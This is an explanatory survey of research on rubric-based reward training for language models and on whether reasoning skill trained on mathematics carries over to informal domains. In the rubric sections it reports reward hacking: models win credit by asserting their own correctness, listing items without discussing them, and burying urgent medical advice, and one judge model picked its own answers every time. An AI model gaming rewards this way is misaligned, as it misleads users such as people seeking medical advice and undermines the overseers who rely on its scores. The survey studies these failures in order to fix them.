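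Another remedy is to keep changing the criteria. Many rubrics contain stock items such as "well-organized", which a model can satisfy by opening every answer with a neat bulleted summary, whatever the content. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step. All responses to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. If several criteria are nearly the same, dropping them independently may not help. With three such criteria and a dropout rate of 50 per cent, all three are absent only one time in eight, so a variant of the method drops similar criteria together.

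Yang and colleagues again used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a check. Without dropout, the science score Claude gave an 8-billion-parameter model fell 21.5 points from its peak. Dropping about half the criteria reduced the fall to 16.4 points. Averaged over the last third of training, dropout raised the score from 50.4 to 57.4 in science and from 28.2 to 30.1 in medicine. Dropout slowed the decline but left the peak scores about the same.

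Some judges also give credit for what a response claims about itself. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes responses that earned credit by stating that they were correct or that they met the rubric. After 600 training steps in one run, all eight responses got full marks on 41.2 per cent of questions, so the marks could not be used to rank them. The paper suggests requiring the judge to quote the passage that meets each criterion and to ignore claims of success. Marks fell when the researchers regraded responses with such a judge, so the original marks had been too generous. This supports stricter marking, but regrading can't show whether a model trained with the stricter judge would write better responses.

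### Rubrics that leave things out

A judge can also apply a rubric correctly and still reward a bad answer. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel compare medical responses from before and after training with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 per cent when it did not. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

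They suspect this happens because it is easier to list what an answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong. In the rubrics they examined, 90.2 per cent of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6 per cent depended on whether claims were true or something undesirable was absent. During training, responses grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

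*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to the weighted sum. Its experiments measure two things: coverage, the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria, and appropriateness, the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote about the main decision in each case. Training did not use the physicians' criteria. The figures below are for a model with 4 billion parameters.

| Training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
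|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

After training on the weighted sum, the model answered "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters. The answer failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the advice to see a doctor should not be buried in the text.

The researchers found the incentive for this before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a concrete item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, and recommending a needless high-risk test didn't lower it at all. Paraphrasing an answer changed the reward by about 1 point, so the effects of the deletion and the needless test were no larger than noise.

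Their remedy is to group related criteria and give credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. In the bicarbonate example, we could group the dose with the reason for a partial correction, and the formula with the interpretation of the blood test. The brief response with the right dose would keep its reward of 0.57, while the one with no dose would drop from 0.67 to 0.43, so the brief response would now score higher. But the response that recommends all 780 units would also keep its reward of 0.43 because it meets both criteria in the second group, so points from one group can still make up for failure in another.

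Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. The full method scored better than the weighted sum in both columns of the table, and its answer about the baby's fever was half as long and met both criteria. Appropriateness was still well below the untrained model's 54.1, though that model's cautious answers left out much of what HealthBench requires. Having the judge mark the whole list at once recovered nearly 40 per cent of the lost appropriateness, which may help explain why Gunjal and colleagues got better results from one overall mark than from a sum.

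Shortening the answers by 42 per cent left their appropriateness unchanged, so length was not the whole problem. Rubrics also don't always make answers longer. In a small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026) with criteria curated by experts, the rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while responses became a third shorter. The researchers measured this on the same 81 prompts they used to choose the best version of the model, so the gain may be somewhat overstated. *RubricArmor* (2026) recommends finding and repairing a rubric's defects before training, which developers could combine with any of these remedies.

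### What human experts preferred

Most of the results so far, including those that suggest harm, rely on marking by models. Physicians wrote the criteria for the appropriateness scores, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied them. Model judges can disagree sharply when they have no rubric. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two such judges compared a model's science answers from before and after rubric training. One preferred the answers from before training about 1 per cent of the time, and the other about 90 per cent. Both almost always preferred the trained model's creative and other writing.

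Gunjal and colleagues don't report human ratings of their trained models, but Goel and colleagues do. They recruited 25 machine learning experts to compare research plans a model wrote before and after training for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. The work took 225 hours.

| Question | Trained model's plan preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better meets the requirements? | 77.1% |
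| Which investigation is sounder? | 72.5% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

This is good evidence that rubric training can improve open-ended work, as judged by experts. But the average overall score rose only from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, and nobody carried out the plans to see which worked better. The experts also found the new plans more complicated than necessary, a weakness Claude had detected during training. Goel and colleagues had stopped training early and limited plans to 750 words, so a less careful use of rubrics might have worked less well. A panel of models agreed only modestly with the experts' verdicts, at 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

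*CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on hospital records cut off partway through a patient's stay. The judge could see the rest of the record and based its rubric on what the medical team did next. This ties the criteria to real events, but it also treats the team's decisions as the standard. The researchers tried to justify this by excluding patients who died or returned to hospital within two years.

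Two orthopaedic surgeons compared the new model's responses on spine cases with those of other models, and two family doctors did the same for cases involving obesity. None of them knew which model had written which response. The surgeons preferred the new model to the original in 89.5 per cent of comparisons, and the family doctors in 62.7 per cent. Against GPT-5, the surgeons preferred the new model in 85.6 per cent and the family doctors in 48.0 per cent. When GPT-5 judged the same comparisons, it chose its own response every time.

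Rubric training may explain only part of these preferences. The physicians rated only a version of the model whose weights Nagar and colleagues had blended with the original model's after the training. On the researchers' own rubric test, training raised the score from 75.3 to 78.0 per cent, and blending then raised it to 84.9.

The developers organised both expert studies themselves. Outsiders do not yet seem to have run a test in which they choose the questions, recruit the experts and compare models trained with and without rubrics. For medical advice to the public, it would be especially useful to know whether physicians also prefer the untrained model, as the model judges did.

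The physicians in Nagar and colleagues' study also disagreed about what makes a good response. The new model's responses were nearly three times as long as GPT-5's. The surgeons liked the exhaustive lists, and one commented that missing something is medical negligence. The family doctors wanted the answer first and fewer tests, because their resources are limited. A rubric that rewards every additional test would suit the surgeons but teach the model to give the family doctors worse advice.

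## Does skill trained on mathematics and code carry over to informal domains?

A model that has learned to check its own algebra might also reread a contract more carefully. If so, developers could train it on mathematics and code, where exact checks are easy to run, and rely less on rubrics and learned judges in law or medicine. But the training might also make its legal advice worse, for example by teaching it to always commit to a single answer. Since 2024, researchers have looked for both effects by training models in one domain and testing them in others.

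### The evidence from 2024

For its September 2024 announcement of o1, OpenAI had people compare anonymous answers that o1-preview and GPT-4o gave to difficult open-ended requests. They preferred o1-preview by a large margin in mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not on some language tasks.

The science scores show a similar pattern. On GPQA, o1 beat GPT-4o by 33 points in physics but by only 8 in biology. GPT-4o scored about the same in both subjects (59.5 per cent in physics and 61.6 per cent in biology), so o1 had nearly as much room to improve in biology. Physics questions usually involve more calculation, which may be where the training helped.

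In January 2025 ARC Prize pointed out that o1 scored much lower in professional law than in mathematics and logic on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. That gap could exist even if the training helped in law, because the law questions may be harder or depend more on memory. To judge whether it helped, we would need to know how much the law score had improved. OpenAI reported that o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 subjects, but it did not say what o1 had trained on, so some of those gains may have come from training in the subjects themselves.

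There was also reason to doubt that written reasoning helped much outside mathematics. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gathered 1,218 comparisons from 110 conference papers. Each compared a model's score when it wrote a chain of thought with its score when it answered directly.

| Kind of task | Average gain from a chain of thought |
|---|---|
| Manipulating symbols, such as sorting words or tracking a coin | 14.2 points |
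| Mathematics | 12.3 points |
| Logic | 6.9 points |
| Everything else | 0.7 points (from 56.1 to 56.8) |

They then ran their own tests with 14 models on 20 sets of questions and found the same pattern. On MMLU, as much as 95 per cent of the gain from chain of thought came from questions where an equals sign appeared in either the question or the model's response. Chain of thought mainly helped models carry out calculations. It did little for questions that need no calculation, such as where on a river you could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day (at a waterfall).

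A test of legal argument was one exception, with one of the largest gains outside mathematics and logic, but marking essays did not benefit. Most of the tests asked for a short answer or a choice between options, so they provide little evidence about writing a legal opinion. Sprague and colleagues also studied models that reasoned because a prompt told them to, and suggested that models with more training in reasoning might do better on informal tasks.

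### Trial and error or imitation

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) used about 47,000 mathematics problems to train Qwen3-14B-Base, a model that had so far mainly learned to predict text. They trained one version by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended on whether the final answer was right. They trained another to imitate a larger Qwen model's solutions, using only those that reached the right answer.

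| Average score on four tests each | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, programming, planning and a healthcare exam | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, common sense, instructions and false claims | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0, but its four individual scores average 51.0.)

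Reinforcement learning and imitation both taught the model mathematics, but imitation made it much worse at ordinary tasks. This seems to be partly because in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts, so its writing changes less. Huan and colleagues asked both trained models for a resignation email and counted the tokens that the original model would have ranked differently. They found 14 after reinforcement learning and 158 after imitation. The 158 included many repetitions of "Wait", which is useful in a hard calculation but not in an email.

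The second row of the table overstates how much skill carried over. Most of the improvement comes from the planning test, where reinforcement learning raised the score from 10.7 to 65.4. When another team tested the same untrained model in 2026, it scored 54.3, so the 10.7 probably reflects how Huan and colleagues ran the test. Without the planning test, the average rises from 36.6 to 46.2 with reinforcement learning and only to 37.5 with imitation. On the healthcare exam, the most informal subject of the four, reinforcement learning raised the score by 2.6 points and imitation lowered it by 2.8.

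The other team's paper, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), describes using Huan and colleagues' mathematics problems to train the same Qwen model and Gemma-3-12B, a Google model already trained to follow instructions. Here are some of its results for reinforcement learning.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
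| GPQA (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Healthcare exam | 36.1 | 37.0 | 39.2 | 38.7 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Answering questions in a conversation | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| Following instructions | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Training on the same problems made Qwen better at science and worse at using tools, while Gemma became worse at science and better at using tools. Qwen also became worse at following instructions, whereas it had improved slightly in Huan and colleagues' experiment. We therefore can't generalize about the effects of mathematics training from one model's results.

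Scores on the healthcare exam barely changed for either model, but the exam was a poor test of reasoning. Cheng and colleagues looked at which answer option each model gave the highest probability, so the models could not write a chain of thought first.

Imitation had mixed results too. It raised Qwen's science score to 56.1, compared with 47.3 from reinforcement learning, but lowered Gemma's score on a programming test from 30.5 to 8.9. A Qwen model wrote the worked solutions, so they were probably easier for the smaller Qwen to copy than for Gemma. After imitation, both models scored 0 on a test that asks whether a text contains made-up claims. Guessing yes or no should get some of those questions right, so the models probably failed to answer in the expected form. Some apparent losses of ability may therefore be changes in answer format.

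### Why the same training can help or harm

Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mainly changes which strategies a model chooses. In their simplified mathematical model, training strengthens some strategies and eventually eliminates the others. Among the strengthened ones, the model keeps its original preferences. On a new task, its chance of choosing a suitable strategy is then

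P(strengthened and suitable) / P(strengthened),

where P is the probability that the model would have chosen such a strategy before training.

Suppose a model given a legal question starts with a calculation 50 per cent of the time, compares earlier cases 30 per cent of the time, and asks for missing facts 20 per cent of the time. Suppose training on mathematics then stops it from asking for facts and makes the other two starts proportionally more frequent. The chance of a suitable start rises from 30 per cent to 37.5 per cent (0.3/0.8) if the question calls for comparing cases, but falls from 20 per cent to zero if an important fact is missing.

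Real training is less extreme than this, but it does seem to narrow the range of strategies. For each of 240 questions in mathematics, science and programming, Cheng and colleagues compared 16 answers from Qwen before training with 16 from after it. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the original model's 16 answers, though the original model might have used some of these strategies if it had made more attempts.

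A narrower range of attempts could hurt search, which relies on variety. But mathematics training also helped Qwen on a planning task that it rarely solved, raising the share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 per cent.

### Which domains benefit?

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested transfer between six domains. Their dataset, GURU, has 92,000 automatically checkable problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic, reading tables, and predicting what a program will do. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time and tested them on all six.

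Models got better at mathematics, programming and science even when they had trained on other domains. They improved little in the other three domains unless they had trained on problems from those domains. In one kind of logic puzzle, the solver works out from clues who lives in which house. Three 7-billion-parameter models trained mostly on mathematics and science scored 1 per cent or less on these puzzles, while a model trained on all of GURU scored 39.4 per cent.

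Formality alone doesn't explain which domains benefit from training in others, since logic puzzles are as formal as equations. The GURU paper suggests that the difference comes from the data a model was trained on before reinforcement learning. That data included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, and on this account training in almost any domain could bring that knowledge out. This is plausible, but the paper did not measure how often each kind of problem appeared in the earlier data. If the explanation is right, law and medicine, which GURU does not include, might benefit as well, since people have written so much about both.

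*When Domains Interact* (2026) reports much the same pattern for a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base. The model's mathematics scores improved with training in any of four domains, its science scores improved somewhat, and its logic and puzzle scores depended mainly on training on similar problems.

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 openly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning, on tests that included law, medicine and finance. On average, the models gained 2.87 points on tests from their training domains and lost 3.19 points on tests from other domains. One programming model gained 30 points in its own domain and lost 23 elsewhere. If the average counts each model equally, that model alone accounts for about 1.3 of the 3.19 points lost.

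These models differed in many ways, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one model, each on 40,000 problems. One trained on mathematics, one on programming, and one on questions from subjects that require more background knowledge. Training on either mathematics or programming helped with the other, but did not reliably help with law, medicine or finance. Training on the knowledge questions helped with mathematics and programming, but its benefits did not carry over well from one informal subject to another.

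This is the most direct evidence against transfer to informal domains, but the model had only 1.5 billion parameters and may have known too little law for better reasoning to help much with legal questions. Zhang and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model improved on a Chinese legal benchmark after rubric training on general requests. Larger models may transfer more between informal subjects, though the two experiments also used different rewards and training questions.

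Even within law, training can improve some tasks more than others. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) trained a judge model mainly on criminal law from Victoria, Australia, and tested it on American law. The model's accuracy rose by 16.2 points on yes-or-no questions about housing statutes but by only 4.3 points on bar exam questions, which involve more complicated situations and competing conclusions.

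Developers can train a model on several domains at once. In the GURU experiments, a model trained on a mix of all six domains did about as well in each as a model trained only on that domain, and sometimes better. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) proposes choosing the mixture during training. Its method estimates whether a training step in one domain would also help in the others, by comparing the directions in which each domain would change the model's parameters.

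### Training on conversation instead

Most of these experiments rewarded correct answers. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training questions or the kind of reward mattered more. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on sets of 5,000 prompts, scoring its answers with either an exact check or a reward model trained on human preferences. The last two columns of the table show how often a judge model chose the trained model's answers to open-ended requests over those of a fixed comparison model.

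| Training | MATH-500 | Programming (HumanEval) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Imitating mathematics solutions | 65.8 | 62.2 | 5.2 | 25.5 |
| Mathematics, exact check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Half mathematics, half conversation, reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

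Training on mathematics with an exact check produced 71 per cent of the improvement on Arena-Hard that training on conversation did, and 45 per cent of the improvement on AlpacaEval. That is a lot of transfer, but some of it may be of basic skills. The untrained model was poor at answering requests of any kind, so just learning to give complete, orderly answers would have raised its scores.

Training on more problems with known answers did not close the gap. Ma and colleagues' General-Reasoner was trained on 46 times as many prompts, drawn from many subjects, and scored 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard. Keeping the mathematics problems and changing only the reward also made little difference. Closing the gap required both open-ended requests and a reward that covered more than the final answer.

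Training on conversation improved mathematics scores nearly as much as training on mathematics, even though the reward model was never given a correct answer. Training with the exact check still did better on the hardest problems, scoring 14.3 per cent on recent AIME exams against 11.7 per cent. This suggests that an informal reward can improve formal reasoning, but mathematics may be unusually easy to improve in Qwen models. The GURU paper cites experiments in which random or incorrect rewards raised mathematics scores, most clearly in Qwen.

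The conversation scores have a different weakness. A model judged the answers, and it may share some of the reward model's preferences. The advantage of conversation training persisted when Yin and colleagues used a version of Arena-Hard that discounts length and formatting. But giving a pleasant answer to an everyday request is very different from giving sound advice on a contract.

### What does a new domain need?

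ARC Prize argued in January 2025 that a model can learn to reason accurately without human-written examples in domains with strong checks, but needs such examples to reason well across more domains. Yin and colleagues' results count against this as a general rule, because their model improved at both conversation and mathematics without examples to copy. Imitating 5,000 conversations lowered its Arena-Hard score from 26.5 to 12.6, though better examples might have helped. People still contributed the comparisons that the reward model learned from, but they didn't supply worked reasoning.

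By December 2025 ARC Prize had put less emphasis on examples, writing that AI can reliably automate a type of task if the model knows enough about the subject and the task provides a verifiable feedback signal. The first condition fits the GURU results and may explain why Hu and colleagues' small model did badly in law. The second leaves open whether the feedback has to come from the same domain. If transfer were strong enough, feedback from mathematics could replace some of the feedback needed in law, but the experiments so far suggest that it would not replace all of it.

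Berman, who built the ARC-AGI system that searches in English, thinks models learn reasoning separately for each subject, so training on mathematics or code teaches a model the logic of that subject. He thinks some of this carries over, for example from mathematics to economics, but that models never acquire a single skill of logical reasoning they can use everywhere.

Uneven transfer fits Berman's explanation but doesn't prove it, because Cheng and colleagues' mathematical model also predicts uneven transfer. Their model assumes one shared set of strategies for all subjects, from which a trained language model may select the wrong one. Telling a language model which strategy to use on a legal question could help distinguish the two explanations. If it then reasoned well, it already had the skill but hadn't been applying it. If it knew the relevant law and still made elementary mistakes,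 Berman's explanation would look stronger.

OpenAI's olympiad researchers expected their training method to carry over to other domains, which is a weaker claim than saying that a model trained on mathematics will be good at law without further training. In the 2025 interview with Sequoia Capital, the host asked whether being great at competition mathematics makes a model great at everything else. Alexander Wei answered that his team had concentrated on general techniques for reinforcement learning, which he hoped would improve models in other domains. Noam Brown said that the next step was to build the techniques into OpenAI's other models, and that this would take time.

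### Can the scores of today's models settle it?

Leading models now do well on many professional exams. In the test of Colombian law, the best model answered about nine in ten questions correctly. Hu and colleagues cite a score of about 93 per cent for GPT-5.2 Pro on GPQA, compared with 77 per cent for o1 in 2024. These scores could mean that reasoning skill from mathematics and code has spread to other subjects, but they don't establish it.

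A high score in law could have causes other than transfer from mathematics and code. The model may be larger than its predecessor, or it may have been trained on more legal text, on law exams with known answers, or with rubrics that lawyers wrote. Companies rarely publish enough about their training to rule any of these out. According to The Decoder's report on the "universal verifier", OpenAI was already rewarding answers to subjective tasks in 2025, so its models' results outside mathematics probably don't come from transfer alone.

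There is some evidence in medicine that direct training adds something a strong general model lacks. Nagar and colleagues trained a small model on hospital records, and surgeons usually preferred it to GPT-5. However, family doctors were about evenly split, and the surgeons may have preferred the small model more for its longer lists than for its reasoning.

A company could measure transfer by training a copy of one of its large models further on mathematics and code only, and comparing it with the original. Lawyers would mark legal opinions from both without knowing which model had written which. They would need to check the arguments as well as the conclusions, because the training could make the model more persuasive without improving its legal reasoning.
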